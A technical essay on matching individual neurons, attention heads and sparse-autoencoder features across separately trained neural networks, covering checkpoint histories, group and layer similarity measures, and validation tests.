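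Neurons look more stable by a different measure. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) found the vocabulary token most strongly associated with each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and for 75.4% of neurons that token was the same after instruction tuning. The two findings are compatible because a neuron can keep its association with a token while its importance for a task changes. Either way, the inherited index identifies which neuron to test in the fine-tuned model, but the test is still needed to determine whether that neuron does the same job.

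## What checkpoints can settle between networks trained separately

Independent runs have no common ancestor, so researchers can't match their units by inherited numbering. But if the developers saved checkpoints, a researcher can see when a unit took on its role and what it did before that. Two heads in one run that look the same at the end of training may have formed at different times, and the difference can sometimes help match them with heads in another run.

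### How twins separate

Suppose several neurons feed one output, and e is the output's error on an example x. Gradient descent changes the weights of neuron j in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_j}=e\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x+b_j),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_j}=e\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j^{\top}x+b_j)\,x$$

These expressions contain only the neuron's own weights and quantities that all the neurons share. Two neurons with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore change by equal amounts at every step and stay identical. The same argument applies to two attention heads that have the same four matrices.

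Equal incoming weights are not enough. Suppose two ReLU neurons without biases both have incoming weights (1, 0), and we train them for one step on the input (1, 1) with a target output of 3, a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Outgoing weights | Output before the step | Incoming weights after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | (1.1, 0.1) and (1.1, 0.1) |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 | (1.15, 0.15) and (1.05, 0.05) |

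Before the step, both networks compute the same function. After it, the first network still has twins and the second doesn't.

Noise separates identical units only if it affects them differently. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that training on small random batches of examples leaves identical units identical, because both receive the same batch. Dropout separates them because it can switch off one and not the other. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) uses the term "invariant set" for a region of weight space that training on random batches cannot leave, and the weight settings with identical units form such a set. The paper finds that gradient noise can pull training towards simpler subnetworks, so more noise does not always make units more distinct.

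Designers can also deliberately break the symmetry between units that standard networks have. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) studies layers in which the designer removes or fixes some of the weights before training, differently for different neurons. Two neurons may then both be able to compute a feature, but one needs much larger weights, which biases training towards the other. If one assignment of features to neurons needs clearly smaller weights than any other, independent runs tend to learn it, and a neuron's position in the layer becomes evidence of which neuron it matches in another run.

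In an ordinary run, random starting weights make every pair of units at least slightly different, so whether two units remain near duplicates depends on whether their difference grows. Suppose two units differ by one millionth and the difference doubles every 50 steps. At step 500 the difference is only about 0.001, and the units would still be near duplicates in a checkpoint. By step 1,000 the difference has doubled 20 times, which multiplies it by about 1.05 million and brings it to about 1. Units that start a thousand times closer together need only ten more doublings, or 500 more steps. Runs with very different starting weights can therefore separate their units at similar times.

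Two units that start out different can also become near duplicates during training. If the difference between them halves every 50 steps, it falls from 0.1 to one ten-millionth within 1,000 steps.

### The plateau before units take on roles

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analyzed this separation mathematically in a simple case. A fixed network, the teacher, produces the target outputs, and a second network, the student, is trained to reproduce them. Both have one hidden layer with an S-shaped activation function. The hidden units' outgoing weights are all fixed at 1, so training changes only the student's incoming weights. The model is useful here because each teacher unit is a role, so the roles are known in advance.

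Their main example has three student units and three teacher units. The teacher's incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The overlap between two units is the dot product of their weight vectors, and the student's units start with overlaps of at most 10⁻¹² with the teacher's. Training soon reaches a plateau where the error stops falling. There, with K units on each side and a small learning rate, every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit:

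$$R^{*}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}}$$

For K = 3 this is about 0.26. The plateau is unstable, and the tiny initial differences in overlap grow until each student unit specializes, with its overlap rising to 1 for one teacher unit and falling to 0 for the other two. At first this change barely affects the error, so a flat loss curve doesn't show that the units are still alike.

Suppose two students, A and B, start from different random weights and train with the same teacher, and a researcher matches their units by overlap. On the plateau, every unit in A has an overlap of about 3·0.26² = 0.2 with every unit in B, so all six one-to-one pairings have a total overlap of about 0.6. The three units in A differ slightly because each also has a component unrelated to any teacher unit, but those components are different in B, so they don't favour any pairing. After specialization, each unit in A has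 an overlap of 1 with one unit in B and 0 with the others, so the best pairing has a total overlap of 3 and the next best has 1.

With three equally important teacher units, the student's units all specialize at the same time, so timing does not distinguish them. Saad and Solla found that when the teacher's units differ in importance, the student's units specialize in order of importance, so a unit's place in that order identifies its role. In this model, though, the finished weights also identify the role, so timing adds nothing. It could add information only if the score used for matching did not distinguish two finished units.

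Inoue, Park and Okada showed in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that the more alike the teacher's units are, the longer ordinary gradient descent takes to leave the plateau, where the student's units have not yet taken on separate roles. Some near duplicates in a trained network may therefore be units that further training would separate.

### When the student has spare units

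When a student network has more units than its teacher, training can leave the spare units in several states. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) report that the spare units' weights shrink to zero in the original model. When they rescaled the outputs so that the student's total matched the teacher's, the spare units became copies instead. With two teacher units and four student units, student units 1 and 2 both came to reproduce teacher unit 1, and student units 3 and 4 reproduced teacher unit 2. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), where the teacher's outputs were noisy, the spare units carried no information about the teacher and only picked up noise. With ReLU neurons, however, all the student's units kept some overlap with the teacher's.

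A unit that has shrunk to zero has no counterpart in the other run, and one that has fitted noise probably has none either. Duplicate units have more than one possible counterpart. If both runs contain two copies of each of two roles, then 2!·2! = 4 of the 24 possible pairings are equally good.

Checkpoints don't help with those copies. In the analysis by Richert and colleagues, the difference between two copies is the slowest thing to settle. If one copy's weights are slightly too large and the other's slightly too small, the two errors nearly cancel in the output, so training corrects them very slowly. The difference shrinks as 1/√α, where α is the amount of training, so halving it takes four times as much training. One copy therefore remains a little larger than the other at every checkpoint, but which one depends on the run's starting weights. Any two copies in another run will also have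 a larger and a smaller member, so pairing larger with larger would always work and would not be evidence of a shared role.

### When previous-token heads form

Language models have no teacher to define the roles, so researchers have to define them with tests. Trott tested for previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), using ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head at 16 checkpoints, Trott measured the average share of attention that tokens gave to the one just before them, then took the highest value in the network.

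This maximum began to rise near step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. Larger models tended to start slightly earlier, rise more steeply and reach a higher peak. The correlation between two runs' curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The layer containing the strongest head varied more. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The timing results also held under another measure, the ratio of attention to the previous token to attention to the current token, but those for layer position did not.

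A correlation of 0.99 means that most runs rose at about the same checkpoint. By comparison, two idealized curves over 16 checkpoints, one jumping from 0 to 1 at the twelfth and the other at the thirteenth, have a correlation of only 0.86. The correlation can't be used to order events that happen between checkpoints. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, but the last two of those were at steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 900 would both first appear at step 1,000.

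A larger limitation for matching is that the maximum does not follow any particular head. Here is an invented example with two heads in one run and one in another:

| Previous-token attention | Step 512 | Step 1,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, head P | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Run A, head Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Run A, maximum | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Run B, head R | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

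The two runs' maximum curves have a correlation of 1, but head R resembles head P at step 1,000 and head Q at the end. Trott's measurements therefore show very well when a role appears, but they don't match individual heads between the runs. As Trott notes, they also cover only attention, not what the heads contribute to predictions.

### Following individual heads

Roles do move between heads in real models. Rivière and Trott followed two heads in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model, 3:1 and 3:2, which both attend to the word that clarifies an ambiguous noun. Disabling 3:1 did more harm early in training, and disabling 3:2 did more harm later, which they call "passing the baton". When they moved the clarifying word, 3:1 still attended to it, but 3:2 attended to whatever word now came directly before the noun.

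The developmental measurements were repeated on all nine seeds of this model, using all 154 published checkpoints. In every seed, attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. After step 1,000 the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so two heads that formed at steps 1,200 and 1,800 would seem to have formed together.

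Nobody has checked whether the other seeds also contain an early head that follows the clarifying word and a later one that attends to the previous word. This would be a good test because it would distinguish the heads by their behavior as well as their timing.

*Embryology of a Language Model* lists the heads behind each role in four seeds of its two-layer model:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
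|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

A current-token head attends mainly to the token being processed. Seeds 2 and 3 have one head for each role, so their heads can be paired by role in only one way. Seeds 1 and 4 each have two previous-token heads and two induction heads. Their current-token heads match, but the previous-token heads can be paired in two ways and so can the induction heads, which makes four possible pairings in all. Seeds 1 and 2 can't be matched one to one, because seed 2 has only one previous-token head and one induction head.

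Knowing when each role formed doesn't rule out any of the four pairings. In seed 1, previous-token heads began to form before about step 9,000, and induction heads mostly formed between then and step 17,500. The other seeds went through the same stages at slightly different times. This order distinguishes previous-token heads from induction heads, as their attention patterns already do, but it doesn't distinguish 1:6 from 1:7. The connections between heads might help more. If each induction head in both seeds relied mainly on a different previous-token head, pairing the induction heads would also pair the previous-token heads, leaving two possible pairings.

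Telling heads 1:6 and 1:7 apart by their training history requires a separate curve for each. Earlier work by some of the same researchers provides such curves using the local learning coefficient, which measures a model's complexity by how sharply its loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A refined version varies only one head's weights, so it can show when that head becomes different from its neighbours. When the change appears depends on the measure. *Embryology* reports that the induction heads' attention changed mostly after about step 8,500, while the strength of their connection to the previous-token heads had been rising since about step 2,000. Curves from two runs are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure.

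### Whether universal neurons stay universal

For neurons, the closest evidence comes from the three GPT-2 Small checkpoints that Nandan and colleagues examined. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle layers. If universality were reassigned at random, only about 5.6% would have stayed universal, because that was the share of all neurons that were universal at the second checkpoint.

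This is strong evidence that being universal is a lasting property of a neuron. It is weaker evidence that matched pairs last, because a neuron counts as persistent even if its best match in another run changes from neuron 5 at the first checkpoint to neuron 9 at the second. This could easily happen if neurons 5 and 9 are near duplicates. Researchers could count these changes from the same correlations, since a neuron keeps its number throughout its own run. All three checkpoints also come long after the first 1,000 steps or so, in which the Pythia heads formed, so researchers can't use them to tell when a neuron and its match first became alike.

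### When history separates two candidates

Suppose heads A1 and A2 in one run are tied with heads B1 and B2 in another at the end of training. Let p₁(t) and p₂(t) be some measured property of A1 and A2 at checkpoint t, such as previous-token attention, and let q₁(t) and q₂(t) be the same property of B1 and B2. One way to compare histories is to add up the squared differences between paired heads over all checkpoints, so that a lower total is better. The straight pairing (A1 with B1, A2 with B2) beats the crossed one by

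$$2\sum_t\big(p_1(t)-p_2(t)\big)\big(q_1(t)-q_2(t)\big)$$

This has the same form as the margin for near duplicates, so it is zero if the two heads in either run have the same history. If both pairs differ in unrelated ways, the products tend to cancel. History can therefore distinguish two candidates only if their trajectories differ and the same difference appears in the other network.

Here are some invented values:

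| Previous-token attention | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The final checkpoint adds nothing to the margin because all four heads are equal there. The first two add 2·(0.5·0.4 + 0.6·0.5) = 1.0, so pairing A1 with B1 fits the histories better. If B1 and B2 had formed together, the margin would be zero at every checkpoint.

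However, a positive margin does not settle the match by itself. Two heads almost never form at exactly the same step, so every run has an earlier and a later head, and pairing early with early always gives a positive margin, even when the gap between them is due to chance. If a head of this kind is equally likely to form at any step between 1,000 and 4,000, two interchangeable heads will form 1,000 steps apart on average. A researcher needs several seeds to see whether the gap is larger and more regular than that.

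A second property gives a better test. Suppose nine runs each have two previous-token heads. The researcher labels them early and late, then measures something else, such as how much attention each head gives to commas. If the heads are interchangeable, the early one is equally likely to have the higher or the lower value in each run. The chance that it has the higher value in all nine runs, or the lower value in all nine, is 2/2⁹, or 1 in 256. The second property should not increase with a head's age, since the early head would then score higher for that reason alone.

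No number of checkpoints can determine how to match units that form together and stay interchangeable. Even a pairing that passes these tests is based on similar development (one of Trott's five axes), not on descent.

### Testing one pairing at many checkpoints

A pairing algorithm can match the units afresh at every checkpoint, or match them once at the final checkpoint and apply that pairing to all the earlier ones. The second method is possible because each unit keeps the same index throughout a training run. It is a stricter test because the algorithm chooses the pairing without using the earlier checkpoints.

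Sharma, Kwok and colleagues did this for VGG-16 image classifiers in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024). They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, matched the units after training, and applied that same reordering to checkpoints from throughout training. Without reordering, the error on the line between the finished networks rose by about 70 percentage points. With it, the rise was only 3 to 8 points at every stage of training. The early results are less impressive because the error has less room to rise when both networks still make many errors. Guessing among ten classes gives 90% error, so the error between two networks that are wrong 60% of the time can rise by only about 30 points before it reaches that level.

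When the networks were matched afresh at each checkpoint, weight matching failed to align them before about epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), even though the final pairing shows that a good reordering existed all along. Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching depends on large weights, which appear late in training, and that it can align lower layers sooner than higher ones. A change of partners between early checkpoints may therefore reflect a failure of the algorithm rather than a real change of roles.

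They also tested the final pairing in two more ways. First, they copied both networks during training and trained the copies further with new data orders. The pairing computed from the original networks still worked for copies made after about epoch 5. Second, they pruned one network repeatedly, each time removing the smallest 20% of its remaining weights and retraining. They then used the pairing to find and remove the corresponding weights in the other network, and retrained it from an early state. This second pruned network matched the accuracy of the full network with as little as 7% of its weights. Without the pairing, the procedure failed at every level of pruning. The pruning test is more demanding than averaging because it depends on which connections between specific units survive.

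Another of their experiments gives less support to individual pairs of units. They matched networks A and B separately to a third network, C, and then compared A with B in the resulting order. The barrier between A and B was much higher than after matching them directly, though it fell as the networks became wider. Matching through C must therefore have paired many units differently. The matching algorithms may be the cause, or several pairings may fit about equally well.

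A whole-network test can't distinguish near duplicates, because swapping two of them hardly changes the averaged network. To test one disputed pair, a researcher can compare the chosen pairing with a version in which only the two candidates are swapped:

1. Match the units at the final checkpoint, and list the pairs with small margins.
2. Keep the pairing fixed, and compute the margin of each disputed pair at every earlier checkpoint. For heads, attention patterns on the same text are convenient.
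3. Compare checkpoints that have had the same amount of training, from runs that used the same training algorithm, since AdamW alone can change how stable heads are across seeds.
4. Look for a period in which the margin is clearly larger than the sampling error. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so 20 of them in a row with a small positive margin are not 20 separate pieces of evidence.
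5. Check the result on a second property or in further seeds.

The margin may also change sign during training, as it would for heads P and Q if run B had a second head that stayed weak throughout. The pairing then depends on the stage of training, so the researcher should say which stage the claim is about. If the swap makes no difference at any checkpoint on any measured property, the evidence supports only matching the two heads in one run, as a group, to the two in the other.

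## Comparing groups, subspaces or learned features instead

Two networks can agree about a group of units even when the pairing of single units is undetermined. Suppose A1 and A2 are near duplicates in one network, B1 and B2 are near duplicates in another, and the correlations between the networks are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

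The best one-to-one matching has a total correlation of 2.70, and swapping the twins' matches lowers it only to 2.68. Treating each network's twins as one group and averaging the correlations between groups gives 0.945 between the twins in A and those in B, 0.80 between A3 and B3, and 0.15 for each of the other two combinations. The best pairing of groups then has a total of 1.745 and the alternative 0.30, so the margin rises from 0.02 to 1.445.

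Group matching involves clustering the units within each network, averaging the scores between clusters, and pairing the clusters with the Hungarian algorithm. The hard part is deciding where a group ends. If units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do units 2 and 3, the correlation between units 1 and 3 can be as low as 0.62. With a cut-off of 0.8, the three form one group if a chain of similar units is enough, but not if every pair must meet the cut-off. A group match is less trustworthy if it disappears when the cut-off changes slightly.

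### Groups in image classifiers

One-to-one matching left many channels in *Convergent Learning* without a good partner, so the researchers also looked for groups, in two ways. First, they predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In conv1, the penalty cut the prediction to an average of 4.7 channels and raised the error from 0.170 to 0.235. In conv2, it cut the prediction to an average of 2.5 channels and raised the error from 0.372 to about 0.39. The heaviest penalty, which presumably removed nearly all the weights, gave errors of about 0.5. A few channels therefore predict a conv1 channel fairly well, but a conv2 channel only roughly.

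*Convergent Learning* concludes that small groups of units in the two networks span similar subspaces, though the individual units differ. The deeper layers gave poor predictions even without a penalty. The fitting may be at fault, since a light penalty lowered the conv4 error from 0.478 to 0.423. A penalty only restricts the choice of weights, so the unpenalized fit should have done at least as well on its training data.

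The second method, spectral clustering, puts the channels of both networks into one table of correlations and divides them into groups that are strongly correlated internally. In conv2, one group had four channels from the first network and three from the second, all of which respond to green objects. Another had three channels from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. Some groups had channels from only one network. The researchers chose the initial number of groups, 40 for conv1 and 100 for each later layer. Correlations between the networks also helped to form the groups, so it is not surprising that many groups contain similar units from both. Clustering each network separately before comparing the groups would be a stricter test.

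### Using duplicates to recover a network

Duplicates can also help to identify neurons. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) recovers a teacher network's neurons by training wider students to imitate it. Students the same size as the teacher tend to get stuck during training. For one teacher with four hidden neurons, none of 20 students of that size learned to imitate it exactly, but the method recovered the teacher from students with eight or more hidden neurons.

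In a student that imitates the teacher perfectly, every teacher neuron has at least one copy, with the same incoming weights up to sign or scale. Any other neurons cancel out or contribute something simple, such as a constant, and they vary from student to student. The method uses this difference:

1. Train several wide students on the teacher's outputs.
2. Pool the first-layer neurons of all the students and cluster them by their incoming weights.
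3. Discard clusters that are too small or whose members point in different directions.
4. Replace each remaining cluster with one neuron.
5. Repeat for the next layer, then fine-tune the whole reconstructed network.

Suppose the teacher has two neurons, p and q, and three students have four each. The first student has two copies of p, one of q and a stray neuron that does nothing. The second has one copy of p, two of q and a stray, and the third has two copies of each. Clustering the 12 neurons groups the five copies of p together and the five copies of q together, leaving the two strays. The method recovers p and q without matching individual copies across students.

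Martinelli and colleagues used students four times as wide as the teacher and recovered 118 of 150 artificial teachers, 111 of them with exactly the right number of neurons. For 10 of 15 networks trained on images, the reconstruction exceeded the original neuron count by less than 10%. The worst case was a ReLU network with 64 neurons, whose reconstruction had about 123.

A researcher could apply the method to each of two independent runs, which would merge any exact duplicates, and then match the recovered neurons. Clustering the neurons of the two runs directly has no such theoretical support, because independent runs don't compute exactly the same function. The computation required is also a problem, because the students must imitate their teacher almost perfectly, and so far this has worked only for small networks.

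### A perfect score without a single counterpart

Another option is to compare whole layers. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as highly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Bali and colleagues used on the residual stream, compares which inputs each layer treats as similar. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give its linear form as

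$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Here are two layers of two neurons each:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| B2 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

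B1 is (A1 + A2)/√2 and B2 is (A2 − A1)/√2, so layer B is layer A rotated by 45 degrees. Every entry of YᵀX is 2.83 or −2.83, and the squares add up to 32, which is the numerator of CKA. The denominator is 5.66 × 5.66, which is also 32, so CKA is exactly 1, as is CCA. The layers hold the same information, but no neuron has a counterpart in the other layer, because every neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every neuron in B. B1, for example, is equally similar to A1 and A2.

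CKA can also be low when every neuron has a perfect match. If layer B is a copy of A with the second neuron's activations multiplied by 10, each neuron has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart, and CCA is still 1. But CKA falls to 0.71, because it gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more. Kornblith and colleagues consider this an advantage, since networks trained from different seeds tend to share their directions of largest variation. They also prove that any measure that ignores all invertible linear changes, as CCA does, gives the same score to all full-rank layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Such a measure therefore can't distinguish between full-rank layers of 4,096 neurons compared on 1,000 images.

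CKA needs plenty of inputs as well. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that the usual CKA estimator gives inflated scores on small samples. For two unrelated layers of p neurons with independent, bell-shaped activations, linear CKA on n inputs is roughly p/(n + p). With 1,000 neurons per layer, this is 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and about 0.01 for 100,000. An unbiased version of CKA removes this inflation.

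How well one layer predicts another is a different question. If layer B contained only a copy of A1, A would predict B perfectly, but B would predict only half of A's variance. In *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams warns against confusing prediction with geometric similarity and recommends reporting several measures. A recent review that Williams cites found well over 30 such measures.

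### Whether the individual axes matter

The rotated layers raise the question of whether training fixes the individual neurons or only the space they span. If it fixes only the space, independent runs should have arbitrarily rotated neurons, and rotating one run's neurons further should not change how well they match another's. Khosla and Williams call this the arbitrary basis hypothesis, and they call the alternative, that training fixes the individual neurons, the convergent basis hypothesis. Their soft-matching score can distinguish between them because, unlike CCA and CKA, it changes under rotation. In the two-neuron example, the average correlation of the best pairs falls from 1 to 0.92 when a copy of A is rotated by 22.5 degrees and to 0.71 when it is rotated by 45 degrees, while CKA stays at 1.

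In the pairs of image classifiers described earlier, gradual rotation lowered the score in both early and late layers. This is good evidence for the convergent basis hypothesis in those networks, but it doesn't show that most neurons have close counterparts, because the score would also fall if only some neurons did. Khosla and Williams describe the axes as similar but "obviously not identical".

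They suggest that the activation function is responsible, because it acts on each neuron separately. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn this idea into a theorem in *Contravariance Theory*. A ReLU neuron's output has a bend where its input crosses zero. In the example, if both layers pass through ReLU, A1's bend lies where A1 = 0 and B1's lies where A1 + A2 = 0. No linear map can move these bends, so the next layers can't agree up to a linear map if they use those neurons.

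The theorem assumes that two networks' values before the activation function agree exactly, up to a linear map and a constant shift, at two successive layers. Each neuron the task uses in the first of those layers then has its own counterpart in the other network. The task uses a neuron if its inputs fall on both sides of the bend in the neuron's activation function and the next layer takes input from the neuron. If solving the task requires at least 60 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 60% must match.

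This is a reason to compare two successive layers rather than just one. But real networks never agree exactly. Yamins and Nayebi also have a version for approximate agreement, though a high CKA score alone doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also doesn't help with twins, because it counts repeated axes only once for ReLU and excludes exact duplicates for the smoother softplus. The argument doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no activation function applied to its separate coordinates.

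### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to match in the first place. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to split a model's activations into more meaningful parts. In the common TopK type, it turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature activations z, then reconstructs h from that list:

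$$z=\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each feature's direction is its column of W_dec, which the SAE multiplies by the feature's activation and adds to the reconstruction. The order of the features is as arbitrary as the order of neurons in a layer, so researchers have to match features too.

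Some evidence suggests that different models share features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, which found that the feature spaces of sparse autoencoders recur across language models, especially in the middle layers. That finding concerns collections of features. When a single feature has no match in another model, the cause may be the autoencoders rather than the models, so it matters how often features recur across autoencoders trained on the same model.

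Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that over 90% of features recurred between GPT-2 seeds in other early work, but they point out that those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK.

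Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

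Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet its assigned partner in another SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. The shared fraction was smaller for larger SAEs and for SAEs with more features active at once, and it rose with longer training.

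### Replies to the 30% figure

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, answer that high consistency is achievable. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, which is the average cosine similarity of matched features rather than the share of features that recur. If 70% of features had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.40, the average would also be about 0.80. Song and colleagues had also tried several settings and kept the most consistent ones. Average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent features and 0.51 for the rarest.

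The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK and the closely related BatchTopK the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty more stable than TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found the same as Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, though their ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Part of the disagreement may come from rarely active features, which lowered the average consistency of ReLU SAEs in Song and colleagues' experiment.

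Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and called a feature stable if it reappeared in both other runs. The stable share was 64% with 64 features active at once, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. These percentages depend on the size of the SAE and the rule for counting a match, so they don't show that newer SAEs are better than Paulo and Belrose's. Each of the three groups also trained all its SAEs on data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match.

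A control with an untrained GPT-2 supports using recurrence as a test. Few features in that model were stable, but many still received convincing automatic explanations.

### How the indeterminacy comes back

SAEs can also have repeated units. In an artificial test with 80 true features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features each. The learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the features of two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. When an SAE has spare features, several may fit one true feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different ones.

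Rotation can also make learned features ambiguous. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but those in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The runs found the same plane but divided it into different directions, much like the two rotated layers above.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The features that rarely reappeared in other runs lay mostly in a subspace that did reappear. The main directions of that subspace in one run fitted the unstable features of another run almost as well as those of the first. But the subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so knowing that a feature lies in it restricts the feature's direction only moderately. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than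 removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their being active less often.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the stable features could also be arbitrary members of a shared subspace that happen to pass the 0.7 threshold. They compared when matched features were active and found a median correlation of 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best. This wide margin makes an arbitrary match unlikely. It doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result, because Lim and colleagues tested matched features, and the shared subspace is an explanation for unmatched ones.

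Features with many close neighbours in the same SAE recurred more often, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because training could more easily produce different directions in crowded regions. Using six measurements from a single SAE, including this crowding, a simple classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. This helps a researcher who can't train several SAEs, but the classifier only estimates whether a feature has a counterpart and doesn't find it.

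Comparing groups may help here too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that broad clusters of features with related meanings may be more consistent across seeds than individual features.

### Which comparison supports which claim

| What matches | Claim it supports | Claim that needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | These four units and those three respond to the same inputs | One particular unit is the counterpart of another |
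| Layers, by CCA | The layers hold much the same information, up to a linear map | The same information is prominent in both |
| Layers, by CKA | The layers treat the same inputs as similar | Individual neurons match |
| SAE features, across SAE seeds | This direction doesn't depend on one SAE's starting weights | The model uses this direction in its computation |
| SAE features, across models | Both models have a feature that responds to the same inputs | An unmatched feature is absent from the other model |

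The right level of comparison depends on what the researcher wants to do in the second network. Knowing the matching group is enough to switch off everything that detects green objects. But editing one head without changing its near duplicate requires a match between individual heads, which a score for a group or layer can't provide.

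## Checking and reporting a claimed correspondence

A matching program returns a pairing even when the two networks have nothing in common, so a claimed counterpart needs checks that a wrong pairing would fail. Checks that take little time and compute come first, since there is little point in removing units from a language model to test pairs produced by a bug.

### Tests with a known answer

The simplest check is to copy network A, shuffle the copy's units at random, run the matching program on the two networks and count the units it pairs correctly. Incorrect pairs point to a mistake in the code, such as moving a neuron's incoming weights without its outgoing ones, or to a search that gets stuck.

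One or two successes on this test don't show that a matching method is reliable. Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, ran it on 50 small networks in each of nine settings. Weight matching missed some of the shuffles in seven settings, most often in untrained networks with only two hidden layers. When it failed, it usually misplaced only a few units. Their own method, which adjusts soft versions of the pairings in all layers together, recovered every shuffle.

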